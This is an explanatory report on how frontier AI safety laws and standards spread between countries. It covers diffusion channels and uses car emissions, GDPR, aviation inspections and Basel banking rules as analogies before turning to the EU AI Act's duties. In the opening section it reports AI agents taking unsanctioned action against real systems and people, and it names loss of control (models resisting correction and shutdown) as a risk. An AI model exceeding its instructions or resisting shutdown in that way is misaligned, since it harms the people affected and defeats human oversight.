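# How national rules and standards for frontier AI safety spread to other countries

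## What counts as one country's AI safety rule spreading to another?

Frontier AI safety rules are laws, codes and company policies that aim to prevent large-scale harm from frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. The European Union, South Korea and California have passed laws that single out such models. Most other governments are still deciding whether to copy those laws, adapt them or ignore them. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's choice makes another government more or less likely to make the same choice.

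The rules mostly address three dangers: that a model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that it could carry out cyberattacks, and that it could resist correction and shutdown, which the field calls loss of control. Mild cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions have already happened. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an account of nineteen events, over ten test runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

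A model acquires such abilities in training, and every product built on it has them too. The developer is therefore the obvious party to regulate, but most countries do not have one. Schwab and colleagues' twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, are AI middle powers, meaning that they host no frontier developer but have enough market or regulatory weight to affect how people use the models. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but based on estimated computing power, neither firm reaches California's legal threshold for a frontier model. Each of the twenty must govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax", though it can still set terms for selling to its own people. Few are likely to produce a frontier developer soon. The cost of a final training run has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to figures in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and on that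 trend a single large run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

### Training compute

A statute has to specify which models it covers, and it is hard to judge whether a model is "highly capable" before its training is finished. Several lawmakers have instead used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the scale with one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at that speed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that the most capable of these models could cause. Reaching that threshold would take about 53,000 A100s for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, and more in practice because chips run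 below their top speed in real training.

Heim and Koessler list six advantages of a training compute threshold. Compute tends to rise with capability, and so with risk. A developer can calculate it cheaply, and can estimate it before training starts, while a regulator still has time to act. Cloud providers could check the figure without seeing inside the model. The threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute will generally end up with a weaker model. It also spares small firms, which cannot afford that much compute.

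They recommend a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer testing, because compute is a crude guide to a model's danger. Techniques that developers apply after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes ways to stay under the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model or using far more computation when the model answers. Regulators in practice rely on the developer's own compute figure, even if cloud providers could in principle check it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

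A numerical threshold is the easiest part of a law to copy, but the same number can have a different effect in another country. The EU counts computation spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic data, while Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, so two countries could both set a threshold of 10^25 operations and cover different models. Frontier training compute has also doubled roughly every six months, so a threshold copied two years late is about sixteen times lower relative to the largest models than it was in the original law. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's research database, *Data on AI Models*, instead defines "frontier" as the top ten models by compute at release, so its cutoff rises as models grow, while the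 EU's number stays fixed unless the EU amends it.

### Four things called "standards"

People in this field use the word "standard" for at least four things, and some of the disagreement about who copies whom comes from mixing them up.

A statute is a law that a government can enforce by punishing those who break it. The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state, and *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that it also covers providers abroad whose systems' results affect people in the EU.

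A technical standard is a voluntary specification that experts agree on in a standards body. It can become close to compulsory once a law or contract refers to it. The European version, a harmonised standard, gives anyone who follows it a legal presumption of complying with the EU law it covers. Schwab and colleagues found that no harmonised standard for general-purpose models existed yet at the end of July 2026.

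A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) names the three best known: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A company can change its own framework unless a law prevents it.

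A voluntary pledge is a promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. In 2023, the G7 governments' Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems.

Some documents fit more than one category. Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. So "Country B has adopted the EU standard" could mean that B passed a law, that its standards body approved a specification, or that a firm with an office there signed a code. Only the first makes the rule binding under B's own law.

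### Spread through companies and spread through law

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of spread. De facto spread happens when companies follow one jurisdiction's rule in places where it is not law. De jure spread happens when another jurisdiction adopts a similar rule in its own law. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules through the pull of the EU's market, without a treaty, and it can take either form.

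An American developer that tests a model so that it can sell it in Germany is just obeying EU law. De facto spread begins if the developer also gives its customers in Brazil the tested model when it could have sold them an untested one. De jure spread begins if Brazil writes the test into its own law. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that de facto spread can make de jure spread easier, because a new law costs companies less when they already comply with the foreign law it copies.

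### The four channels

*Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), the opening article of a symposium on how free markets and democracy spread, groups the reasons a government might follow another's lead into coercion, competition, learning and emulation (imitation). *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012) briefly defines all four.

Learning means using another country's experience to estimate what a policy would do. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) suspect something similar happened in Africa, where governments with little AI policy capacity may have used the African Union's strategy as a template. Competition means setting policy in response to rivals for investment and trade. In the same study, 59 of the 74 national strategies aim at becoming an AI leader, which gives those governments a reason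 to watch how heavily their neighbours regulate. Coercion means that a powerful state or international body imposes a policy, usually by making something the weaker party wants conditional on it. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU might use trade rules this way to promote its AI law. Imitation means adopting a policy because respectable countries have it, regardless of what it achieves. Endorsements of "ethical AI" may be an example, since they appear in 68 of the 74 strategies, while fewer than 35 mention human dignity.

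None of these examples is a proven case of a rule spreading. The trade-rules example was a forecast, and the other three rest on interpretations of documents that are consistent with more than one channel.

Researchers can distinguish the channels when they have enough cases. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found all four: cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with nearby cities, imitated bigger ones and gave way to state governments. Only a handful of jurisdictions have binding rules for frontier AI, most of them very new, so the evidence has to come from tracing individual laws.

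### Four depths of adoption

A rule can take hold in a new country at four depths:

1. Shared wording: a strategy, bill, guideline or statute uses another jurisdiction's terms or definitions.
2. A binding duty: a law in force requires somebody to do something.
3. Enforcement: an authority checks whether they did it, and acts if they did not.
4. Changed conduct: a developer does something that it would not otherwise have done.

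Many jurisdictions have AI safety provisions, but few of those provisions are binding. Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions in four areas (risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions, and incident reporting). Sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions had something in at least three areas, yet only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Enforcement looks even weaker, since almost none of the evaluation bodies they found had the power to act on their own results. The study's categories came partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well.

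That study coded legal texts and did not observe practice, the fourth depth. Text and practice can differ widely, as a related area shows. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) examined public lists of the AI systems that governments use. The US list has 21 of the 23 kinds of field the study tracked, including one for how to appeal, but on average agencies had filled in only 55 percent of the entries. Argentina's list has five fields, all filled in. Gilardi reports something similar for labour rights. Countries that traded with strong protectors of workers tended to strengthen their own protections, and the effect was larger on their laws than on how they applied them.

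A rule need not pass through the depths in order. In de facto spread, developers change their conduct without a new law. A country can also impose a binding duty that every developer already meets, in which case only the penalty for stopping changes.

### Telling borrowing from coincidence

In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton heard a paper that compared marriage customs across many tribes. He objected that some of the tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, so the speaker would be counting copies as independent cases. Researchers who study diffusion can make the opposite mistake and count independent cases as copies, because governments that face the same shock may respond alike without looking at one another. Simmons and colleagues therefore take independent choice as the null hypothesis, and anyone who claims diffusion has to produce evidence that the choices were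 not independent.

Faveri and Bhasin's study shows how little similarity proves on its own. They searched for national AI strategies across 205 states, found 95 countries with one, and coded 74 documents that they could obtain in English. Support for domestic AI research appears in 71 of the 74, but this is almost no evidence of borrowing, because any government that wants an AI industry will think of funding research. Agreement is lower on policies that are harder to pass, with fewer than 30 strategies focusing on legislation and regulation. Faveri and Bhasin interpret the faster convergence after 2020 as support for diffusion, but their counts aren't enough to establish it. The number of strategies in the sample swings from three in 2017 to eighteen in 2019, and governments reacting separately to the same advances in AI could produce the same pattern. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that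 the causes remain underexplored.

Suppose Country A passes a law requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents to a regulator, and Country B passes a similar law a year later.

Timing is the weakest evidence that a rule spread. If country A passed its law before country B, A cannot have copied B's finished law. B may have copied A's, but both legislatures may instead have been reacting to the same alarming incident. Closeness in time is not a reliable sign of borrowing either. Das and Guha compared 120 pairs of AI registers, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 means identical lists of fields. Pairs that appeared within two years of each other scored 0.540, against 0.504 for pairs further apart, a gap that chance could easily produce.

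Shared wording is stronger evidence, provided that the wording is unusual. If both laws define a serious incident by death, serious harm to health and disruption of critical infrastructure, both may have taken the list from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that publishes a similar definition. An odd deadline or a drafting mistake that appears in both laws is much better evidence. In the best example, which Gilardi retells, Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so closely that its law referred to the Mexican constitution and listed Venezuela itself as a tax haven. Such text proves copying but doesn't show the motive. Its absence proves little, since country B's drafters could take country A's idea and write their own text.

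A year of meetings between B's ministry and A's regulator would show that B had the chance to learn how the reporting duty worked. Research on American states found that policies spread more where officials had more contact. But AI officials from many countries meet at the same summits, and most of those meetings lead to no law.

Drafting records are the best evidence of whether A's law influenced B's. An impact assessment that compares A's law with the alternatives and explains what B kept and dropped would show that B's drafters used it. But governments sometimes cite outside examples or pressure to justify a decision they have already made. Gilardi notes that ministers have used the demands of international lenders to push through reforms they wanted anyway. Earlier drafts can show whether this happened. If B's ministry had drafted a reporting duty before A proposed one, the idea was B's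 own, though A may have supplied wording or political cover.

The same records can help identify the channel. If it was coercion, they should contain a demand from A and show what B stood to lose. If it was competition, they would show attention to B's economic rivals, whether or not A was one of them. Learning requires results, and after a single year A's regulator would have few incident reports. If B's drafters said at that point that A's system had proved itself, imitation would be a more likely explanation than learning.

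## How did rules on cars, privacy, aviation and banking spread?

Frontier AI laws are too new to show which channels work, but older rules have had decades to spread. Car exhaust rules spread largely because carmakers that already met a strict standard lobbied other governments to adopt it. Europe's privacy rules spread partly because companies changed their practices abroad and partly because legislatures elsewhere wrote similar laws. In aviation, a country's airlines can be barred from adding routes if its regulator fails an inspection. Banking rules spread to most of the world despite weaker enforcement, and some countries that adopted them complied only on paper.

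### Cars: exporters that lobbied for the strict rule

California set the first car emission standards in the United States in the early 1960s because of conditions in Los Angeles, as the political scientist David Vogel told Fox (2018) in *Why California Goes Its Own Way on the Environment*. Other states soon prepared to follow. At congressional hearings in 1967, carmakers argued that the way they built cars required a single national standard, according to a history by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Congress let only California set stricter standards than the federal ones. In 1977 it allowed other states to choose between the two sets. According to Vogel (2015), in *Regulatory Excellence*, about a quarter of them chose California's, and the federal government adopted virtually all of California's stricter standards, usually a few years later. By 2025, seventeen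 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them.

According to *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S.* (Ma and Woods, 2022), Vogel coined the term "California effect" for the spread of the state's strict rules to other jurisdictions, and he regards car emissions as the prime example. Many economists had instead expected a "race to the bottom", in which governments weaken their rules to attract business. *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (Saikawa, 2013) summarises Vogel's explanation. California buys too many cars for manufacturers to give up the market, so they pay for the research and new production lines needed to meet its rules. Once they have the technology, they want their own governments to require it too, because otherwise local rivals can undercut them with cheaper, dirtier cars.

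Car emission rules also spread between countries. In 1970 the United States proposed cutting exhaust emissions by 90 percent, although it postponed the change until 1983. Japan, which exported cars to America, tightened its own rules soon after the US decision and had them in force by 1978, before the Americans did. In Europe, Germany and the UK proposed adopting the US standards, but France, which sold few cars in America, vetoed the idea, and Europe wrote a more moderate rule. In the 1980s German carmakers got some of the stricter European standards they wanted. They were already building cleaner cars for the US market, and their position strengthened the German government's case for stricter rules, according to *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010).

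Saikawa counted two countries with comprehensive car emission standards in 1976, forty-six in 2000 and sixty-seven in 2009, thirty-six of them developing countries. No treaty required these standards. Saikawa found that countries were more likely to adopt them when more of their car exports went to places that already had them, and when rival exporters had adopted them. Perkins and Neumayer found a similar pattern with a different method. They graded the strictness of developing countries' standards from 0 to 4 over the period 1993 to 2008, and found stricter standards in countries that exported more cars and parts to strict markets, after controlling for fixed differences between countries and for shocks that hit all countries in the same year. A general worry about smog would not explain why a country's rules tend to resemble those of the countries it exports to, although it might explain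 the growing number of countries with standards.

Foreign investment seems to matter as well. Perkins and Neumayer found stricter standards where foreign carmakers had invested more, though their investment data had many gaps. Lobbying may be one reason. Saikawa learned from interviews with managers, researchers and officials in China that firms with the cleaner technology had lobbied the government to adopt the European standards. Domestic firms strongly opposed the standards, but the government, which wanted cleaner air and a more advanced car industry, adopted them in 2000.

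Perkins and Neumayer give two reasons why manufacturers that already have cleaner technology lobby other governments to require it instead of just selling the clean car everywhere. Advanced engines and catalytic converters need better fuel, which refineries often do not supply until a government makes them. Cleaner cars also cost more to build, and buyers in poorer countries are sensitive to price. So the best-known case of a strict rule spreading through the market depended heavily on other governments passing laws (de jure spread), and companies lobbied for those laws.

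The California effect has limits even within the United States. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, studied what states' industries spent on reducing pollution of all kinds between 1977 and 1994, and found that California played at best a minor role. A rule about a product reaches other states when the product is sold there, but a rule about how a factory operates applies only where the factory is.

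Carmakers can also lobby against stricter rules. In 2025 Congress rescinded California's authority to ban new petrol cars from 2035, after Toyota, General Motors and others had asked for relief from the state's rules. In June 2026 the federal environment agency sent Congress four more of California's permissions for possible repeal. A judge blocked that move in September (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*), and by November senior Republicans were asking an appeals court to overturn the ruling (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). Companies that had invested in meeting one standard had a reason to spread it, but much less reason to support a later one that would make them replace most of what they sold. California's ability to lead also depended on the federal government allowing it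 to set its own rules.

### One version or two

The legal scholar Anu Bradford took Vogel's idea and asked when a single jurisdiction can set rules for companies worldwide without any other government doing anything. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, lists five conditions:

1. Market size: the jurisdiction has so many well-off consumers that companies will pay to keep selling there.
2. Regulatory capacity: it has the expertise to write good rules and the power to punish firms that break them, including by shutting them out.
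3. Strict rules: its rule is the toughest, so that a company that meets it usually meets everyone else's as well.
4. Inelastic targets: whatever the rule covers cannot easily move away. Shoppers stay in Europe when Europe regulates food, but a bank can book its trades in another country.
5. Non-divisibility: the company cannot keep different versions for different markets, or would lose money by doing so.

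The first four conditions give the EU power over companies that sell in Europe, but only the fifth, indivisibility, turns a European rule into a global one. Bradford describes three kinds of indivisibility. A merger is legally indivisible, so when the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the deal could not go ahead anywhere, although American authorities had cleared it. Data systems can be technically indivisible if a company cannot separate its European users' records from the rest. The most common kind is economic. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it was sold, because large runs of one formula are cheaper than small runs of several. Wages, by contrast, are easy to divide, since a company can pay the French minimum wage in France and a lower one elsewhere.

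The fifth condition depends on which of two costs is lower. Suppose a company has already designed a strict version of its product for Europe. Selling that version in the rest of the world would cost an extra $40 million, while keeping a second, laxer version for those markets would cost $60 million. The company saves $20 million by selling only the strict version, so Europe's rule spreads. If the second version costs only $5 million, the company saves $35 million by keeping both, and the rule does not spread.

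The $40 million should include lost sales as well as more expensive parts. After the United States restricted ozone-depleting gases in spray cans in 1978, European governments mostly did not follow. According to Vogel, American firms that also removed the gases from the products they sold in Europe lost sales there.

Whether a manufacturer builds one version or two also depends on the size of the strict market. Suppose a clean car costs $80 more to build than a dirty one, a manufacturer sells a million cars a year, and a second production line costs $60 million a year. If the strict market takes a tenth of the cars, building dirty ones for everyone else saves $72 million, which more than covers the second line. If the strict market takes four-tenths, the saving drops to $48 million, and the manufacturer does better to build only clean cars. California estimates that it and the states following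 its standards accounted for more than 40 percent of new light vehicles registered in the United States in 2023. Each state that joins makes a second version less worthwhile, so the adoption of a standard by more states can lead companies to apply it everywhere, just as adoption by companies can lead more states to make it law.

A company can also leave the strict market. It will stay only if

profit from the strict market > cost of designing the strict version + the cheaper of (selling it everywhere, keeping two versions)

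where the profit is what the company would earn there before paying any of these costs. Suppose the strict design costs $30 million. With the first pair of figures, $40 million and $60 million, Europe has to bring in more than $70 million to be worth the trouble. If a second version costs $5 million, Europe only has to bring in more than $35 million. A cheap second version therefore makes a company more likely to obey the strict rule in Europe and less likely to apply it anywhere else.

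Bradford gives the example of EU rules on recycling old cars and on the toxic metals in them. The rules had hardly any effect on American carmakers, which had too little at stake because they sold virtually no cars in Europe. Korean and Japanese carmakers sold a great many there, and they changed their cars. Bradford also treats emission technology as divisible, since manufacturers fit different equipment for different regions, whereas Saikawa thinks exporters find it too costly to maintain two production lines. The two views are compatible if the choice depends on the size of the engineering change, because swapping a component is much cheaper than redesigning an engine.

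### Privacy: one law, two kinds of spread

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal ground for using people's personal data and gives people rights to see, correct and delete that data. It is the usual example of the Brussels effect, and it meets Bradford's first four conditions fairly well.

Europe was a market of about 500 million people that few large technology companies could ignore, though some smaller businesses could. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers, who brought them little revenue, on the day the GDPR took effect. Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, and in 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion. The law was stricter than any comparable rules in the United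 States, which had no general federal privacy law. It also covers companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in the EU, so a company could not escape the law by moving its headquarters.

The record on the fifth condition is mixed. Bradford argued in 2014 that Google had to adjust its global operations because it could not easily isolate its European data, but added that companies might develop technology to overcome such difficulties. In 2018 Microsoft offered the GDPR's main rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook, by contrast, changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which put them beyond the GDPR's reach.

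*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert et al., 2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. When someone opens a web page, it often sends requests to outside firms that handle advertising or visitor statistics, and these requests can carry personal data. Websites cut back on these requests substantially, including websites that the GDPR did not legally bind. This is a change in conduct, the deepest of the four depths of adoption, and it happened without a new law in the countries concerned. However, the study covers only the first six months under the GDPR, and a drop in requests is a rough measure of privacy. Google also gained market share, because it lost less business than its smaller competitors.

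Written privacy promises seem to have spread less. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, also from 2022, the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter found that many American online services had privacy policies that treated European and American users differently. This is consistent with the difference in cost. Building two versions of the system that sends a website's data is expensive, but adding a paragraph headed "If you live in the EU" costs almost nothing.

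The GDPR's better-known influence is on other countries' laws. *172 countries with data privacy laws* (Greenleaf) gives the total as of March 2025, counting from Sweden's law in 1973, and finds that the pace had risen to 5.4 new countries a year since 2020. *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey) gives a lower count from about the same time. It is based on the authors' directory of comprehensive laws for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and leaves out laws enacted but not yet in effect.

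Neither number measures how many countries copied the GDPR, because many of these laws are older than it and some of the newer ones owe more to other models. The copying that did happen is de jure spread, while Bradford's five conditions are mainly about de facto spread, as Greenleaf points out in *EU AI Act*. A country can have a GDPR-style law even if every company in it keeps two versions.

Governments had a practical reason to copy the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Under it, companies can send Europeans' data freely to a country once the European Commission has decided that the country protects it adequately. Without that decision, each company has to make its own legal arrangements. Japan obtained this decision in 2019 by adding supplementary rules for data arriving from the EU. It kept data about its own residents under ordinary Japanese law, so it has two sets of privacy rules.

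A country that copies another's law may also find that the original later changes. The European Commission has proposed significant reforms to the GDPR, according to IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*. If the reforms pass, countries that copied the 2016 text will be left with a version the EU no longer uses unless they amend their laws too.

### Aviation: inspections that decide who can fly

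An airline based in one country lands in many others, and most of those have no practical way to inspect its maintenance hangars or pilot training, so they rely on the airline's home regulator. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, governments recognise each other's pilot licences and aircraft certificates as long as the country that issued them meets minimum international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets those standards, but for decades nobody systematically checked whether governments enforced them.

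The United States was the first to check whether other countries met the ICAO standards. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. In 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, began assessing foreign regulators whose airlines flew to the United States or wanted to. It checks whether a country has adequate aviation laws and qualified inspectors, and whether those inspectors find and fix problems. It does not rate the airlines themselves. Countries that meet the ICAO standards get Category 1, and the rest get Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing US flights but cannot add new ones, and American airlines have to stop selling seats on those airlines' planes under their own flight numbers.

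ICAO made its own audits mandatory in 1999. Its auditors visit a country, check its laws and practices against a long list of questions, and give it a score. If they find an immediate danger that the government has not dealt with, ICAO publishes a warning. ICAO cannot ground airlines, but other governments can respond to the warning by refusing new flights.

Thailand fell short under both systems in 2015. Early that year, ICAO's auditors found serious failings, including in how Thailand had certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and in June ICAO published its warning. Thailand set up a new aviation regulator that year and required its airlines to be certified again. ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. The FAA had put Thailand in Category 2 in December 2015 and did not restore Category 1 until April 2025. Thai Airways had ended its last US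 route shortly before the FAA downgrade, so the downgrade had little effect on Thai airlines at first. The restrictions in Japan and South Korea, where they had busy routes, were far more urgent.

Mexico had much more to lose from an American downgrade. The FAA moved it to Category 2 in May 2021, just as travel was recovering from the pandemic. Mexican airlines could not add US routes, while their American competitors could. Mexico changed its aviation law and got its rating back in September 2023.

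Both governments changed how they supervised airlines as well as their statutes, which is strong evidence that inspections can reach the third depth, enforcement. It is harder to show that the ratings prevented crashes, because flying has become safer in most of the world, partly through better aircraft, and fatal accidents are too rare in any one country to compare the years before and after a downgrade. Thailand's two timetables suggest that a bad rating works best when it comes from a country the airlines want to fly to.

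In the terms of the diffusion literature, this channel is coercion. But the United States used access to its airports to enforce standards that almost every government had already agreed to meet, rather than rules of its own.

### Banking: adoption without compliance

Banking regulators faced the problem in Bradford's fourth condition. Money moves easily, so a country that makes its banks hold more capital than foreign banks do may lose business. A bank's capital is roughly its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators responded by agreeing on a common rule. The Basel Committee, which central bankers from a group of rich countries founded in 1974, published its first capital standard, Basel I, in 1988. Britain and the United States had helped this along by agreeing on a joint standard the year before, which put pressure on Japan, whose banks were expanding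 fast with little capital. Basel I required banks to have capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

The Basel Committee has no legal power, even over its members. Emerging economies such as Brazil, China and India got seats only in 2009. Yet more than a hundred countries adopted Basel I, and most of them had no say in it.

Banking rules spread partly because countries wanted foreign capital. Bradford, discussing earlier research by the political scientist Beth Simmons, notes that countries with lenient capital rules have an incentive to adopt stricter ones because investors trust them more. Pressure also came from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which from 1999 assessed countries' financial systems, partly against the Basel Committee's principles for bank supervision. Countries that needed loans after a crisis often had to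 promise reforms. Stricter supervision also helped a country's banks enter foreign markets. Since 1991, US law has made it hard for a foreign bank to open a branch in America unless its home regulator supervises the whole bank properly.

These pressures reward a government for adopting the standard, and outsiders can see adoption much more easily than compliance. In *Governing Finance* (2008), the political scientist Andrew Walter studied how Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand adopted international financial standards after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. He found a good deal of what he called mock compliance, in which a government formally adopts the rules but banks, companies and supervisors depart from them in ways that are hard to see from outside. He expected it most where real compliance would cost local businesses a lot and outsiders would struggle to check.

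A bank can meet an 8 percent capital rule on paper if its supervisor lets it list bad loans as good ones. Suppose a bank has $10 million in capital and $100 million in loans, all of which count in full, so its ratio is 10 percent. Borrowers then stop repaying $5 million of the loans. If the supervisor makes the bank write them off, its capital falls to $5 million against $95 million in loans, and its ratio drops to about 5.3 percent, which breaks the rule. If the supervisor lets the bank keep listing them as good loans, the ratio stays at 10 percent. The written rule, including the 8 percent minimum, is the same in both cases.

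Later research suggests that mock compliance was not limited to Asia or to that crisis. *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries*, a 2020 book edited by Emily Jones, examines eleven cases in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some governments adopted newer and more complicated Basel standards because politicians wanted to attract international capital, or because their banks were expanding abroad. Regulators also wanted to keep up with their peers in other countries. Several governments adopted more of the standards than their supervisors could enforce. Ethiopia, which had closed its banking sector to foreign banks, had little to gain from the standards and mostly did not adopt them.

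The Basel standards changed many banks' behaviour, particularly in countries with capable supervisors. But a list of the countries that adopted them is a poor guide to how many banks changed. In aviation, inspectors visit to check how a government supervises its airlines, and a bad result has a specific consequence. In banking, the assessments usually carried no automatic penalty, and banks supplied the most important figure, the value of their loans.

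### What an AI rule would need

An AI rule can spread through companies only if it affects something that a developer makes once. If a developer changes how it trains a model, or tests it for dangerous abilities before any release, that work covers every customer who uses the model. To limit the work to one market, the developer would need what Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking, which means changing a fundamental feature early in development and then maintaining two sets of technology in parallel. For a frontier model, that could mean a second training run. Other duties are easy to limit to one country. A developer can switch on an answer filter only for users there, or report incidents only to the regulator that asks for them. It can also release a model late in the strict market, or never, if the market is small enough.

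AI rules could spread as car rules did only if some companies already comply and would gain if their competitors had to. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they have no domestic exporter to push for the rules as German carmakers did. Foreign developers with local offices and customers could push for them instead, as foreign carmakers did in China. They would gain only from a rule that is cheaper for them to meet than for their rivals, which means one that takes real work to meet. A duty to publish a short policy document would give them no advantage worth lobbying for. Even developers that lobbied for one rule might well oppose the next, stricter one.

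It takes less for a legislature to copy another country's law. A readable text helps, and so does a reward like the GDPR's free flow of data. But the country also needs people who can apply the law. In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Almada (2025) expects the Act to be less influential than the GDPR and points out that many countries may lack the technical and legal expertise to carry out its provisions on general-purpose models.

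An aviation-style system for AI would need a standard that governments had already accepted, inspectors whom they let in, published results, and something valuable to withhold from countries that fail. That could be access to a large market, advanced chips or the models themselves, and some proposals to certify whole jurisdictions rely on withholding such access. Only a country that the others depend on could impose this penalty. In a country that only uses foreign models, inspectors would examine the government's control over how people use them.

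Mock compliance is a danger on all of these routes because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has tested a model properly. A developer that grades its own safety tests is much like a bank that values its own loans. A rule that depends on test results would need independent testers with enough access to the model to repeat the tests and the power to make the developer act when the model fails.

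## Have EU rules changed how AI developers act outside Europe?

EU rules have probably changed how AI developers act outside Europe somewhat, but this is hard to prove. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers do much of this work once per model, so it also reaches customers outside Europe. But the leading developers had already promised to do most of it before the EU required it, so it is hard to tell what the law has added. The EU has also been able to punish developers only since August 2026, and by early December it had not opened a formal case.

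### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. A developer from outside the EU usually has to appoint a representative there. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build products on their models, have a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Those that release a model openly, so that anyone can download and change it, can skip some of the documentation.

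Models with "systemic risk" carry heavier duties. The process works like this:

1. The developer adds up the model's training compute. Once the total passes 10^25 operations, or the developer knows that it will, the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive.
2. The Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The presumption is rebuttable, so the developer can present evidence that this particular model is not dangerous despite all that compute. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.
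3. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it is unusually capable or has a very large number of users.
4. The developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, which includes deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the buildings and machines that hold it.

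These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify which tests a developer must run or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, gives more detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, 2025) is only for developers of systemic-risk models.

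A developer that signs this chapter writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. For each model, it has to consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of what large numbers of people believe or do. The developer tests the model, usually with independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and estimates how likely and severe each harm is. If these estimates exceed limits it set in advance, the developer has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or withhold it. It then explains its decision to the AI Office in a report on the model.

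After release, the developer continues to monitor the model for problems. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as theft of the model, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

The developer chooses its own risk limits, although it has to justify them. It could therefore set limits that its models will never reach, which would be the kind of mock compliance that Walter found in banking.

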